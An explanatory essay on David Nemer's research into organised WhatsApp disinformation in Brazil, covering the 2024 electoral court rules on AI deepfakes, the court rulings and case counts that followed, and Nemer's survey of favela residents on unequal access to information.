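# David Nemer on generative AI, deepfakes and election disinformation in Brazil and the Global South

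## Nemer's account of disinformation before generative AI, 2018 to 2022

David Nemer is a Brazilian anthropologist of technology at the University of Virginia, where he teaches media studies and directs the Latin American Studies program. He trained in computer science in Brazil and at Saarland University in Germany. He then earned a doctorate in computing, culture and society at Indiana University in 2015 and a master's degree in anthropology in 2021, according to the University of Virginia's *David Nemer* profile. He is also a faculty associate of the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for the study of the internet and society. Between 2012 and 2019 he returned repeatedly to the favelas, or poor neighbourhoods, of Vitória, the capital of Espírito Santo state. In *Technology of the Oppressed* (2022) he described how residents use internet cafés, public computer centres and phones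 to look for work and get by, and he rejected the idea that technology alone can relieve oppression. A late chapter, "Technology of the Oppressor", deals with the far right on WhatsApp. Since 2018, Nemer has watched supporters of Jair Bolsonaro from inside their WhatsApp groups and, later, their Telegram groups.

Drawing on both kinds of fieldwork, Nemer argues that organised people make election disinformation, platforms profit from its spread, and the people with the lowest incomes and the poorest access to information suffer most from it. He developed the first part of this argument during the 2018 presidential campaign, when Bolsonaro, a far-right politician who ran as an outsider after 27 years in Congress, defeated Fernando Haddad of the Workers' Party (PT). Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request, played no part in what Nemer saw.

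Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive. Misinformation is false or misleading content whatever the sharer's intent, and Nemer includes true information that misleads when taken out of context. For example, an invented poll result spread by its inventor is disinformation, but an aunt who forwards it in good faith is spreading misinformation. A deepfake is synthetic or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. A cheapfake misleads without AI, for example through a cut video or a false caption on an old photograph. The memes, clips and manipulated polls that Nemer collected in 2018 are cheapfakes by this definition, though he does not call them that.

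### WhatsApp in Brazil

In 2018 Brazil had about 120 million active WhatsApp users in a population of 210 million. In a 2021 essay for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American research body, Nemer explains the app's popularity mostly by cost. A text message in Brazil could cost around 55 times what it cost in North America. After Facebook bought WhatsApp, the company also made zero-rating deals with phone operators, which made WhatsApp practically free by not counting its use against customers' data allowances. Nemer (2022) writes in *Social Networks and Elections in Times of Disinformation* that Americans connect through Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, while people in much of the Global South, the poorer and formerly colonised countries of Latin America, Africa and Asia, gather on messaging apps. Brazilians use WhatsApp to see friends' pictures, argue about politics and run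 small informal businesses.

On Facebook and Instagram, an algorithm chooses and ranks the posts each user sees, based partly on what that user has viewed before. A false story can spread widely there because the algorithm predicts that people will react to it. WhatsApp has no such feed. A message reaches a group only when a member posts it, and reaches other groups only when someone forwards it. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipients read a message, also keeps the company from looking for coordinated campaigns the way Facebook did in Brazil in 2018, when it removed 196 pages and 87 accounts belonging to one network. If false stories were still spreading widely on WhatsApp, people had to be passing them on, and Nemer wanted to know who they were.

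### The human infrastructure of misinformation

The question first came up in Vitória in December 2017, when Neuza, a 27-year-old woman, showed Nemer a clip on her phone of Bolsonaro insulting a congresswoman. It came from a group called "Bolsonaro our president". Someone had added her to the group, and she did not know how to leave. Fátima, who was 49, had found two men she did not know in her church's group, where they talked only about politics. Nemer's cousins were posting similar material in the family chat, and when he asked who had made it, they could only say that it came from another group. Nemer and William Marks, of Harvard, tell these stories in *A infraestrutura humana da desinformação* (2025), the fullest published version of the study.

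To trace the material back, Nemer searched YouTube for "Bolsonaro WhatsApp grupo" and joined the first four groups whose public invitation links still worked. The groups had 160 members on average. He began monitoring them in March 2018, for one to two hours a day. In August he did a first thematic analysis and used it to sort the members by what they did. At the height of the campaign each group received about 1,000 messages a day, so he must have been reading selectively by then.

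Nemer uses the term "human infrastructure of misinformation" for the organised set of people who make, adapt and pass on false content. An item usually started with an Influencer. Each group had only four or five Influencers, and the name is a little misleading, because they wanted no fame and posted only once or twice a day. They could edit images and video, knew how to reduce a story to a meme, and posted the same content in several groups at the same time. Within 30 minutes of the Brazilian press reporting that the French far-right politician Marine Le Pen had called some of Bolsonaro's remarks unpleasant, the Influencers had released a meme calling her a communist. During the first round of voting, they circulated fake videos of malfunctioning voting machines.

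The Bolso-army came next. These were loyal supporters who had followed Bolsonaro since long before the campaign and helped to run the WhatsApp groups. They repeated and vouched for each new item, copied it to other WhatsApp groups, Twitter and Facebook, and drowned out any doubts with their messages. Nemer saw them expel members for asking about Bolsonaro's absence from television debates or about his family's assets. They also organised harassment by asking ordinary members to pile onto posts on other platforms. The Influencers supplied links to YouTube and Facebook videos critical of Bolsonaro for members to target.

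Most members were what Nemer calls "average Brazilians" rather than Influencers or soldiers. They were men and women of different social classes, many of whom said they had held no strong opinion of Bolsonaro before they joined. They treated the groups as a safe place to check rumours. They greeted new items with a Brazilian flag or the pointing-finger emoji that stood for Bolsonaro's handgun gesture, then shared them in non-political family, neighbourhood and church groups. This explains what Fátima and Nemer's cousins had been seeing. Nemer and Marks compare the process to the two-step flow of communication, an old model in media research in which ideas pass from the mass media to opinion leaders and then to everyone else.

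In a university *Q&A* with Whitelaw Reid (2019), Nemer described a pyramid of separate groups, with small ones for influencers, larger ones for the troll army and still larger ones for ordinary voters. In the later texts, however, all three kinds of member belong to the same group. Both descriptions could be true, but four groups of the same type are much better evidence for the roles inside a group than for a hierarchy among groups.

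It is even less clear who was behind the Influencers. In the main text of the SSRC essay, Nemer writes that Bolsonaro's campaign assembled the infrastructure, but in a footnote he adds that he cannot affirm that the people in it had any affiliation with Bolsonaro or with his party at the time, the Social Liberal Party (PSL). The main-text claim has to be read with this caveat, which Nemer and Marks repeat in 2025. Their evidence comes from former members of the Bolso-army, who told Nemer in 2019 that many Influencers and Bolso-army members had received between R$380 and R$900 a week (roughly US$100 to US$250) to distribute content and manage groups. Even at the lowest rate, a month's pay exceeded the monthly minimum wage of R$954. The former members said that businessmen had financed the network. They did not directly implicate the campaign team, though they said that at least one of the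 people paid later worked as an adviser in Bolsonaro's government.

### Groups and votes

Long observation of this kind is good for showing how a group works, including who posts and who only applauds, how quickly a response to bad news appears, and how long doubters last. It also reveals coordination that a count of false stories would miss, such as identical content appearing in several groups at once. But it cannot show how many votes disinformation changed, and Nemer is not quite consistent on this point. He grants that the exact effect on the 2018 result is hard to verify, then calls it "undeniable" that the infrastructure helped Bolsonaro to win.

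The evidence for the stronger claim comes from members' own accounts. One member, Carlos, wrote that he had not meant to vote in the runoff until he learned that the country was under socialist attack. Nemer found many similar accounts, but many of the members had backed another right-wing candidate in the first round and might well have chosen Bolsonaro over the PT anyway. People who follow an invitation link under a conservative YouTube video are not a cross-section of undecided voters, and there was no comparison group of similar voters outside the groups. Nemer's description of the period also suggests other motives, since more than 13 million Brazilians were out of work and years of corruption had left a deep distrust of politicians.

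Brasil de Fato (2022), a Brazilian news site, cites a study by DataSenado, the Senate's polling institute, in which about 45 percent of respondents said they had taken something seen on social media into account when choosing their candidate in 2018. This figure does not show whether what they saw was false or whether it changed their choice. Nemer and Marks rely on a tally by fact-checking agencies, in which 104 of 123 false stories benefited Bolsonaro. The tally is consistent with a lopsided contest, which Nemer could not have established alone because he joined only groups on one side, but it does not show how many people believed the stories.

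### Disinformation as work

Nemer and Marks later asked what kind of labour all this was, first in a conference paper, *Unraveling Disinformation* (2023). They used Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi's term heteromation, which describes systems that appear automatic but depend on unpaid or poorly paid human work. A standard example is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small repetitive tasks that a customer might think a computer had done. Social media companies similarly rely on users to write the posts and supply the "likes" on which their advertising business depends.

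Ekbia and Nardi distinguish communicative, cognitive, creative, emotional and organising labour, and Nemer and Marks find all five in the WhatsApp groups. Influencers did cognitive work in reading the political situation and creative work in turning it into memes. The Bolso-army did communicative and organising work, made up of small tasks that followed a script or a trigger. Average Brazilians did communicative work when they forwarded content. They also did emotional work in the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's sense of managing one's own feelings to meet the demands of a role. Because they feared expulsion, they kept their questions to themselves and cheered, and their reward was to stay in the group. Nemer and Marks argue that on other platforms, recommendation engines and automated moderation do much of what these people did by hand.

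This case does not fit the original idea of heteromation perfectly. A company usually collects the main benefit, whereas Nemer and Marks name politicians as the beneficiaries here. The usual remedy of better pay and wider recognition also fails, since nobody wants either for this labour. Following the media scholars Jonathan Ong and Jason Cabañes, Nemer and Marks instead suggest that regulators look at how campaigns and consultancies operate, as well as at individual posts.

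Nemer and Marks built the scheme for 2018, but it is also useful for thinking about AI. If software can draft the meme and edit the video, it takes over part of the Influencers' job. Easier editing does not eliminate the separate tasks of vouching for the result among people who trust you, expelling sceptics and forwarding the content to your church group.

### The forecast for 2022

By early 2022, WhatsApp had limited message forwarding and begun to label forwarded messages. Nemer thought these measures were far from ideal but a real nuisance to campaigners, who had turned to Telegram. Telegram was on 60 percent of Brazilian mobile phones, and Bolsonaro's channel had more than a million users. Nemer compared Telegram channels to television because they send messages in one direction and have no limit on audience size. Presumably they also need fewer people to spread messages, because a channel's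 owner reaches every subscriber at once.

Even so, in an interview with the German broadcaster DW, which Brasil de Fato republished, Nemer forecast only subtle differences from 2018. He expected the same people, some of whom would be paid, to use the same methods, since these had already got many of them elected. Newer techniques might make the falsehoods more convincing. He expected the volume to be intense because, with inflation at its highest in 28 years and hunger back, Bolsonaro would have to persuade voters of a reality other than the one they were living in.

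Nemer also explained that he did not trust the platforms to help because their ranking algorithms favour posts that provoke fear or anger, which hold people's attention longest, and the companies sell that attention to advertisers. He cited the testimony of Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, before the US Congress. This argument applies to ranked feeds but not to WhatsApp, which has no algorithm favouring some posts over others. Nemer had made the same distinction a few months before, when he wrote that messaging apps have no recommendation engines and that people keep the anger going there. His account contains two mechanisms, and a remedy for one of them, such as changing how a feed ranks posts, would not address the other.

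The Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which organises Brazil's elections, issues binding campaign rules and judges breaches of them, had negotiated agreements with the platforms. In the same interview, Nemer called this effort welcome and well meant, but too weak without a real commitment from the companies. YouTube had promised to remove videos alleging fraud in the 2018 election, although the election at risk was the one in 2022. Google had offered a commemorative drawing on its home page for election day. Telegram answered the court only after a judicial ban. Brasil de Fato, drawing on a survey by the news agency Agência Pública, similarly reported that the platforms' plans consisted mainly of official information channels and labels on candidates' profiles and posts.

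Later assessments are more favourable to the authorities. In Instituto Igarapé's *Pulso da Desinformação* (2023), researchers agreed with Nemer that the far right had spread its messages far more actively and effectively than the left, the centre or the traditional media. But they also judged that government and civic efforts against disinformation had worked to some extent, though they needed improvement. The assessments differ partly because Nemer spoke before the official campaign began and was judging promises. The court also had enforcement powers. According to a report by the Universidad Complutense de Madrid, it could order the removal of false content that threatened the integrity of the vote, and suspend a platform that repeatedly and seriously failed to comply.

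Nemer warned in March 2022 that if Bolsonaro lost the election, the world should prepare for a more intense version of the attack on the US Capitol. Bolsonaro lost narrowly to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in October, and on 8 January 2023 Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace in Brasília.

### The Zelenskyy deepfake

Nemer's early comments on deepfakes concern Ukraine rather than Brazil. In March 2022 a fake video appeared online in which the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, seemed to tell his troops to surrender. UVA Today, the University of Virginia's news service, asked Nemer and Danielle Citron about it for a Q&A. Citron, a law professor at Virginia who had been writing about deepfakes since 2018, gave quite different answers from Nemer's. She saw her warnings coming true and said that a well-timed fake could turn the tide of a war.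 She also described the "liar's dividend", her and the legal scholar Bobby Chesney's term for the way a liar can dismiss genuine evidence as fake once people know that convincing fakes exist.

Nemer was less impressed by the video. The accent was wrong, the head and voice did not seem authentic, and people outside the two countries quickly debunked it. He thought people could still tell most deepfakes from reality by watching the lips, cheeks and forehead, though this advice was based on the software of early 2022.

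Nemer thought the video's danger depended on where people saw it. People abroad could expose it because they had steady internet connections and several sources to compare. Russians had state-controlled news and blocked platforms. Ukrainians had unreliable connections under bombardment, and people trying to survive have little attention left for checking a video. Nemer did not mention Brazil in this answer, but his reasoning also applies to zero-rating there. A customer whose data has run out can still receive a false video on WhatsApp but may have no affordable way to open the news site that corrects it.

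## Deepfakes and the Electoral Court's rules in the 2024 municipal elections

In October 2024 more than 150 million Brazilians could vote for mayors and councillors in 5,568 municipalities, in the country's first elections since generative AI had come into everyday use. Before the end of February, when the campaign had not yet begun, audio deepfakes of at least three likely mayoral candidates had circulated in WhatsApp groups, according to *Regulating the use of AI for Brazilian elections* (2024) by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. In the recordings, the candidates seemed to criticise or insult public servants and opponents. Brazil had no federal law on the subject, as Santano (2025) notes in *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras*, so the Electoral Court (TSE) wrote its own rules.

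### Resolution 23.732

The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024) amended the court's 2019 rules on campaign advertising. It governed the 2024 campaign; the current rules date from March 2026, according to the court's *Inteligência artificial e eleições*.

Article 9-C contains two bans. Campaigns may not use fabricated or manipulated content to spread notoriously untrue or decontextualised facts that could harm the balance of the contest or the integrity of the election. This ban applies with or without AI, so a cheapfake can also break it. Campaigns also may not use deepfakes, which the resolution defines as synthetic audio, video or both, generated or digitally manipulated to create, replace or alter the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person. The deepfake ban applies whether the content harms or helps a candidate, and even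 if the person shown agreed to it. The definition does not cover still images.

A breach of either ban counts as abuse of political power and misuse of the media. The penalty is loss of the candidate's registration or, after the election, loss of office. Judges can also order the content removed and impose a fine.

Other AI content is legal if the campaign labels it. Under Article 9-B, the campaign must state prominently that the content is fabricated or manipulated and which technology it used. The notice must appear at the start of audio, as a watermark on still images, in both forms on video, and on every page of printed material. Campaigns don't have to label improvements to picture or sound quality, logos and similar graphics, or customary montages that put candidates and supporters in one photograph.

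The rules do not separate very clearly what needs a label from what is illegal. For example, an AI video of an invented voter praising a candidate looks like ordinary synthetic content, but the deepfake ban also covers fictitious people. In *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, Coura, Liz and Gomes object that the rules treat similar cases inconsistently. They point out that deepfakes used to start from a real video, while generative AI can now produce the same result without one.

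Campaigns may use chatbots and avatars to talk to voters if they disclose what these are, but may not use them to simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. If a campaign breaks these rules or leaves out a label, the platform or a judge must remove the content or shut down the service.

Platforms also have duties under Articles 9-D and 9-E. They must provide channels for complaints, improve their recommendation systems, assess their effect on the election and refuse to sell promotion for seriously false content about the electoral process. When they detect such content or a user reports it, they must act without waiting for a court order. They share civil and administrative liability if they fail to immediately remove certain material, including falsehoods about the voting process, hate speech and AI content without the required label. Google and Meta asked the court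 to drop this liability, but it refused.

Nemer's recorded criticism of the court dates from 2022, when he said its efforts were too weak without real commitment from the companies. He was referring to voluntary promises, so his argument only partly applies to 2024. Legal liability is much stronger than a promise, but DFRLab noted that the court had set no standard for measuring platforms' compliance. The court also signed new agreements with platforms in August 2024, according to *Lessons from the pre-campaign* (2024), a study by NetLab UFRJ, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. The resolution required platforms that sell political advertising to keep a searchable public archive of it. In response, Google stopped accepting election ads in Brazil in May 2024, citing technical difficulties, and X stopped too.

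### People outside the campaigns

In May 2024, DFRLab identified a gap in the rules. The rules covered media made by campaigns but, in DFRLab's reading, had no policy on AI content from people without links to a party, candidate or campaign. They also did not establish who would monitor or judge such cases. This gap matters a great deal for Nemer's account, in which most people who spread disinformation are ordinary members of WhatsApp groups.

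The gap is narrower than DFRLab suggested. Article 3-C extends the labelling requirement and the deepfake ban to political content outside the campaign period, and it binds the people and entities who create and share that content. Article 28 lets private individuals campaign online, including by posting an organiser's material in unison. But if the purpose is unlawful, organisers, creators, distributors and participants are all liable in proportion to what they did. The article also bans paying individuals to campaign on their channels or profiles. This ban might cover payments like those Nemer's informants reported from 2018, if a closed WhatsApp group counts as a channel.

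The rules are hard to enforce. Someone who is not running for office has no candidacy to lose, and a judge first has to find out who made the file. Caballero, Ammon and colleagues (2024) explain in *Construindo Consensos* that, under its case law, the TSE does not in principle treat messages in private chats or restricted WhatsApp groups as illegal campaigning, because their reach is small, unless there is evidence that the content spread. This reasoning makes sense for one family chat, but the groups Nemer studied were effective because members carried the same item from one small group to the next.

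### How judges applied the ban

Local judges and regional electoral courts applied the rules but disagreed about what counted as a deepfake. Caballero and colleagues examined 56 regional rulings that used the term "deepfake" and were issued up to 19 September 2024. About nine in ten concerned content from before the official campaign began on 16 August.

In São Paulo, the mayoral candidate Tabata Amaral posted a video with the face of the mayor, Ricardo Nunes, on the body of Ken from the film *Barbie*. The regional court found that this was not a deepfake, because a deepfake makes it difficult to tell reality from manipulation. It also treated the video as political criticism, since Amaral had not asked anyone to vote for or against Nunes. In Minas Gerais, a candidate for deputy mayor of Uberlândia posted a video in which his late grandfather, a former mayor, hugged him. The video carried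 a notice that it was made with AI, but the court ordered its removal, reasoning that the ban applied whether or not anyone was misled.

The resolution's wording supports the Minas Gerais court's reading, because it covers dead people and favourable content, and doesn't require the content to be realistic. The São Paulo reading leaves more room for satire, but it makes the outcome depend on how convincing a judge finds the editing. Article 9-G created a public collection of TSE decisions on removing false content about the electoral process, which judges were to consult, but it was empty when Caballero and colleagues checked.

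Similar differences appear in 60 decisions mentioning AI that the AI in Elections Observatory collected between 16 August and 7 October. The Observatory is a joint project of the research groups Aláfia Lab and Data Privacy Brasil and the news site Desinformante. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI in the 2024 Brazilian elections* (2024) gives two examples. A judge let a São Paulo candidate keep a picture of an opponent in a jail cell because it was obviously crude. In Teresina, a judge suspended an election broadcast because the campaign had not disclosed that AI had produced the music. The picture was surely more hostile than the music, but the duty to disclose AI use is separate and applies even to harmless content.

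### What researchers counted

DFRLab looked for deepfakes from 1 May to 27 October 2024. No tool could reliably pick out synthetic content across platforms, so the researchers searched for mentions of "deepfake", "artificial intelligence" and variants of these terms on websites and blogs, on X, Facebook and Instagram, and in 290 public WhatsApp groups about politics. They also followed 815 official profiles of candidates and would-be candidates for mayor in the state capitals. DFRLab's *Brazil's electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* reports 78 confirmed or alleged cases in 67 cities, a little over 1 percent of Brazil's municipalities.

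Of the 78 cases, 48 were videos, 17 were audio clips and six were images; the format of the other seven is unknown. WhatsApp was the main platform, with 25 cases, followed by Instagram with 13. In 27 cases the content accused a candidate of a crime or other misconduct. Another ten impersonated journalists or news programmes, and eight were humorous. Victims, candidates or others had reported 49 of the cases to the authorities. In six cases, candidates bought advertisements on Meta's platforms to tell voters that a deepfake had targeted them, so Meta earned money from the corrections.

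The total of 78 cases could be too low or too high. It would miss a deepfake that fooled everyone who saw it, because nobody would have called it a deepfake. In an earlier test, a search for "deepfake" in 58,271 posts by would-be candidates returned one result, according to DFRLab's *The challenges of identifying deepfakes ahead of the 2024 Brazil election* (2024). X was also temporarily banned in Brazil during the campaign. But the 78 cases include unproved allegations, and people used the word "deepfake" loosely. In Gravataí, in the south, a judge ordered a council candidate to take down an alleged deepfake showing two opponents as clowns. Another judge later called it a crude montage. It could not have met the legal definition because it was a still image.

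The Observatory collected cases from platforms, the press and fact-checkers between 16 August and 31 October, and concluded that the expected mass use of AI had not happened. It found isolated cases, most of which attracted little attention. Jingles were the main use of AI in the advertisements candidates promoted on Meta's platforms. They particularly helped council candidates with small budgets, who could get a song with their name and proposals in any style from rock to forró. Amaral's campaign ran a WhatsApp chatbot called Rita that answered voters' questions.

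Not all the deepfakes were hostile. Bruno Reis, who was re-elected mayor of Salvador, posted two videos with his face on the body of a man dancing to his jingle. He labelled them on Instagram but not on TikTok. A label would not have made them legal, since the resolution also bans deepfakes that favour a candidate. The videos illustrate a point Nemer made to UVA Today in the 2022 interview about the Zelenskyy video, that deepfakes, like other technologies, can be used for good or evil and make sense only in their social context.

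According to the Observatory, the most consequential fake of the first round was a manipulated image that did not rely heavily on AI. The Observatory did not name it, but a forged medical report published by Pablo Marçal, a candidate for mayor of São Paulo, fits the description. The report falsely indicated that his opponent Guilherme Boulos had entered a clinic because of cocaine use. A fact-check reproduced by NEV-USP (2024), a research centre at the University of São Paulo, said the report dominated the news in the first round. This supports Nemer's emphasis on people over tools, but Marçal, a famous candidate with a large audience, hardly needed a hidden network of Influencers. In *Defesa cognitiva e soberania informacional*, Alves and Marques use the case to study how recommendation algorithms amplify disinformation, a subject closer to Nemer's argument about ranked feeds than to his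 work on WhatsApp.

Some false information came from AI chatbots themselves. Google's Gemini generated the false claim that Fuad Noman had won re-election in Belo Horizonte in the first round, when he still faced a runoff. Meta's assistant listed Nunes under the wrong party. These errors are misinformation rather than disinformation, and Nemer's account of organised groups does not explain them. They do fit his complaint about platforms' promises, because Google had said it would restrict Gemini's answers about elections.

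### Fake nudes of candidates

Fake sexual images or videos targeted at least five women running for office in Rio de Janeiro, São Paulo, Taubaté and Bauru. Amaral was a target more than once. She took legal action after someone put her face on images of an adult actress. On 7 September an account on X posted two fake pictures of her, one in a swimsuit and one with Playboy bunny ears. DFRLab recorded 2,200 likes and 138 shares on the post. Those numbers are small for a city of São Paulo's size, and the pictures quite possibly changed no votes.

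However, votes are a poor measure of this kind of harm. Azevedo (2025), in *Deepfakes contra candidatas nas eleições*, analysed 101 regional court rulings from the 2024 elections, recording the content, the court's reasons, and the sex, race and party of the people involved. White men were the main targets. Azevedo nonetheless argues that deepfakes of women candidates are a form of gendered political violence, because they attack a woman's honour to show that politics is no place for her. This argument is compatible with the count of targets, since the rulings cover only disputes that reached an electoral court and most candidates for mayor are men. The count also gives a fake insult the same weight as a fake nude.

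The deepfake ban offered these women limited protection. The pictures of Amaral on X were stills, which the definition excludes, and DFRLab does not link them to a rival campaign. Article 9-C's wider ban on fabricated content might apply, but only if a judge accepted that a sexual picture from an ordinary account was political content spreading a false fact. Nemer's analysis is also of little help here because it concerns voters who receive disinformation and lack the means to check it, whereas the main victim of a fake nude is the woman in it, even if every viewer knows it is fake.

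### The Fortaleza recording

During the runoff in Fortaleza, the capital of Ceará, an audio recording spread through WhatsApp groups. In it, a voice like that of André Fernandes, a candidate for mayor from Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, said he was afraid his opponent had overtaken him, then talked about handing out money to pastors and community leaders before the vote. The recording was either evidence of vote-buying or a fake, and faking it days before an election would have been a serious crime against the candidate.

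Fernandes said AI had produced the recording and accused his opponent, Evandro Leitão, of being responsible for it. He announced on social media that he had complained to the Federal Police. Comprova, a Brazilian fact-checking project, sent the recording to experts. One found irregular rhythm and intonation, among other signs that someone might have generated, edited or imitated the voice. Another concluded that the voice was Fernandes's. Websites that detect AI audio also gave conflicting results. When DFRLab published its study a month after the runoff, Fernandes had not provided evidence that the recording was false.

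The uncertainty has legal consequences. A cloned or digitally altered voice would be a deepfake under the resolution, but a human impersonator's voice probably would not, because nobody would have synthesised it. The wider ban on fabricated content could still apply to the impersonation. A genuine recording would break neither ban. The judge would need to know which kind of recording it was, and preferably who first sent it, but recipients of a forwarded WhatsApp file cannot see the original sender.

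DFRLab discusses the case as an example of the liar's dividend that Citron described. That fairly describes the risk, but nobody has shown that Fernandes was lying, and a real victim of a voice clone would have said the same things. The same problem arose outside Fortaleza. In Palmas, a mayoral candidate broadcast on television a recording of an opponent apparently calling an employee an idiot, and the opponent said it was a deepfake. International IDEA's *Artificial intelligence and information integrity*, a policy paper on Brazil and Mexico, similarly found no reliable way to identify AI content quickly enough.

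The recording also exposes a weakness in Nemer's comments on the Zelenskyy video, where he stressed access to several sources and visible flaws in the face. Audio has no visible flaws, and in Fortaleza professional fact-checkers with every source they wanted could not determine whether the recording was authentic. With better access to sources, voters would have learned that experts disagreed, which is useful, but they still would not have known whether the recording was authentic.

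### Were the fears exaggerated?

*Don't Panic Yet*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, looks back at predictions of AI-driven manipulation made before the elections of 2023 and 2024. It argues that other factors, including politicians' willingness to lie, largely overshadowed AI's influence on national elections. It names Brazil among the high-stakes elections of the period.

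The Brazilian counts mostly support this. The Observatory expected more AI than it found, and a forged document attracted more attention than any deepfake. Silva, Bueno and Reis (2026), in *Desinformação eleitoral no Brasil*, compared falsehoods that the site Fato ou Boato checked in the 2022 and 2024 elections. They found that stories of electoral fraud persisted and that politicians' speeches helped spread false news, neither of which depends on generative AI.

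The essay's argument has limits. Brazil's 2024 elections were municipal, and a fake that would have little effect in a presidential campaign might matter in a small town where a few hundred votes decide the mayor, though no one has demonstrated such a case. Researchers also saw only public WhatsApp groups, press reports and complaints, so they cannot rule out wider use of AI in private groups. This objection is weaker for large cities, where a fake that reached enough people to swing the vote would probably have leaked into a public group or a newsroom. It is stronger for small towns and for audio. Even if the essay is entirely right about AI's influence on elections, the fake nudes are no less harmful.

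This evidence supports Nemer's account of channels and tools fairly well. WhatsApp was the most common platform in DFRLab's count, and old methods still worked. In a Bluesky post of 29 October 2025 about false content on a police operation in Rio de Janeiro, Nemer similarly listed videos from Gaza, old images and AI-generated material together. He said that powerful people were behind the production of the false content. The 2024 studies give much less support to the idea of an organised infrastructure. Many of the cases look like the work of a single candidate, supporter or harasser. However, DFRLab and the Observatory searched for content, and neither set out to trace payments or follow one item through a chain of groups as Nemer had done in 2018.

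Nemer's claim that disinformation does the most harm to people with the lowest incomes and the poorest internet access remains untested for the 2024 elections. To test it, researchers would have needed to know who received the fakes, what data plans they had and whether they saw a correction.

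## Unequal access and hidden labour in Nemer's work of 2025

Nemer's own evidence for unequal harm comes mainly from the Território do Bem (Territory of Good), a group of favelas in Vitória where he had been doing research for 13 years. He and a team called CalangoLab asked 404 residents which technology they used, which sources they trusted and what they did with false messages. Nemer (2025) gives the main results in *Why Marginalized Areas Bear the Brunt of the Disinformation Crisis*.

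### The survey

Nemer calls the study participatory, but his article does not explain how the team chose the respondents. With a random sample, a figure near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about five points either way. If the team interviewed whoever was easiest to reach, the error could be larger, and nobody could calculate it from the sample size.

Of the respondents, 92.8 percent owned a smartphone, and most relied on mobile data plans, which often limit data and speed. Respondents used WhatsApp (79.7 percent), Instagram (72 percent) and Facebook (47.5 percent), all owned by Meta. Television was the most trusted source, at 78 percent. Nemer describes Instagram (52 percent) and WhatsApp (40 percent) as close behind, although they trailed it by 26 and 38 points. More than 90 percent of respondents believed that social media platforms promote disinformation, and 61 percent trusted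 traditional journalism more than social media content. Even so, they got most of their information through social media.

When the team asked who should be responsible for stopping disinformation, 58.4 percent of respondents said both individuals and platforms, and only 14.9 percent said platforms alone.

Nemer also reports that 55.2 percent thought individuals should verify what they read and share, but only 20.8 percent did so. The 55.2 percent presumably comes from a separate question, because it would be at least 58.4 percent if it included everyone who had answered "both". The exact figures, 55.22 and 20.77 percent, don't correspond to any whole number of people out of 404 either, which suggests that fewer people answered those questions. Nearly a quarter of respondents said they never checked a message before sharing it, so the 20.8 percent probably means people who check regularly,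 with more than half somewhere in between. Residents probably do verify less than they think they should, but the size of the gap depends on the wording of the questions.

The full results appeared as a bilingual booklet. In *New booklet published*, his announcement to other internet researchers, Nemer says that favela residents, who are predominantly Black, engage with disinformation significantly less than people from higher social classes. He uses this to reject the stereotype that favelas are hubs of disinformation because their residents lack education. A survey of favela residents alone cannot establish this surprising result, because the comparison needs similar data on richer people. Nemer does not name the source of that data in the announcement.

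If the comparison holds, the poor engage with fewer falsehoods, so Nemer's claim that they suffer most has to be about the harm each one does. His examples fit this reading. False reports about public safety, health and politics have led residents to skip work, keep children out of school and miss medical appointments. A worker who misses a day can lose income or even the job, and a child who stays at home misses a meal that the family may not be able to replace. The article doesn't report how often any of this happened or mention AI, and none of its figures measures exposure to AI-generated content.

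### A false message on a limited data plan

Nemer attributes the lack of checking to the way people pay for the internet. A hypothetical resident, Rosa, runs out of data a week before she can afford to renew her allowance. She can still use WhatsApp because her plan zero-rates it. In the evening a neighbour forwards an audio message warning that the police will enter the favela in the morning and that the school will be closed. The message has no link or named source.

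Rosa could look for a notice from the school or search for a news report, but both would use data she doesn't have, while forwarding the message to her sister costs nothing. If she believes a false message, she loses a day's pay and her child loses a meal, but if she ignores a true one, they could walk into a shooting. Keeping the child at home may well be sensible, even if Rosa doubts the message. Nemer calls this kind of arrangement, where messaging is free but checking uses data, a "zero-rating trap". It explains how someone can know that platforms carry disinformation and still act on it.

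The mechanism is plausible, but the published figures are not a test of it. Nemer writes that many residents fall into such traps but gives no number. A direct test would be whether neighbours with home broadband check claims more often than residents on zero-rated plans. Some people with unlimited data don't check either. Rosa may also have a television, which uses no data, though a national news programme is unlikely to mention one school in Vitória. The mechanism implies that the form of a correction matters, because a fact-check sent as a link is useless to Rosa but would reach her as a voice message.

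In his Bluesky post on the police operation in Rio de Janeiro, Nemer listed audio messages promoting chaos alongside recycled and AI-generated material. He mentioned the AI content last, as something that was "even" in circulation, and did not say how common each kind of material was. The distinction between recycled and AI-generated images would hardly matter to Rosa, because she would have no more means of tracing an old photograph than of detecting a synthetic one.

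### Nemer's four proposals

Nemer concludes that disinformation is a structural problem, and that treating it as bad behaviour by users excuses the platforms. He proposes public policies that would provide open and equitable internet access, end zero-rating, fund local digital literacy programmes that residents help design, require transparency and accountability for the algorithms that determine what people see, and support community media such as Calango News.

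The first proposal follows most directly from Rosa's case, but a government would have to carry out both parts together. If it banned zero-rating without making data cheaper, Rosa would lose WhatsApp as well, along with any informal business she ran on it.

On the second, Nemer wants more than "superficial media literacy campaigns or one-off awareness workshops". The evidence does not clearly favour his more ambitious approach. Blair, Gottlieb and colleagues (2024) reviewed media literacy programmes in the Global South in *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation*. They advised policymakers to consider light-touch interventions immediately before elections and similar events, because these can be expanded more cheaply. The disagreement is partly about aims. A short campaign might help voters through one election, whereas Nemer wants residents to be able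 to judge rumours about crime and health all year. But a programme designed with one community is expensive to repeat in thousands of others, and somebody would have to show that it works better.

Algorithmic transparency would help with Instagram and Facebook but would do little about WhatsApp groups, where no algorithm ranks the messages. Community media are better suited to that problem. A local outlet can find out whether the school is open and send people the answer in a form they can receive for free. However, the communities that most need such an outlet are the least able to pay for it.

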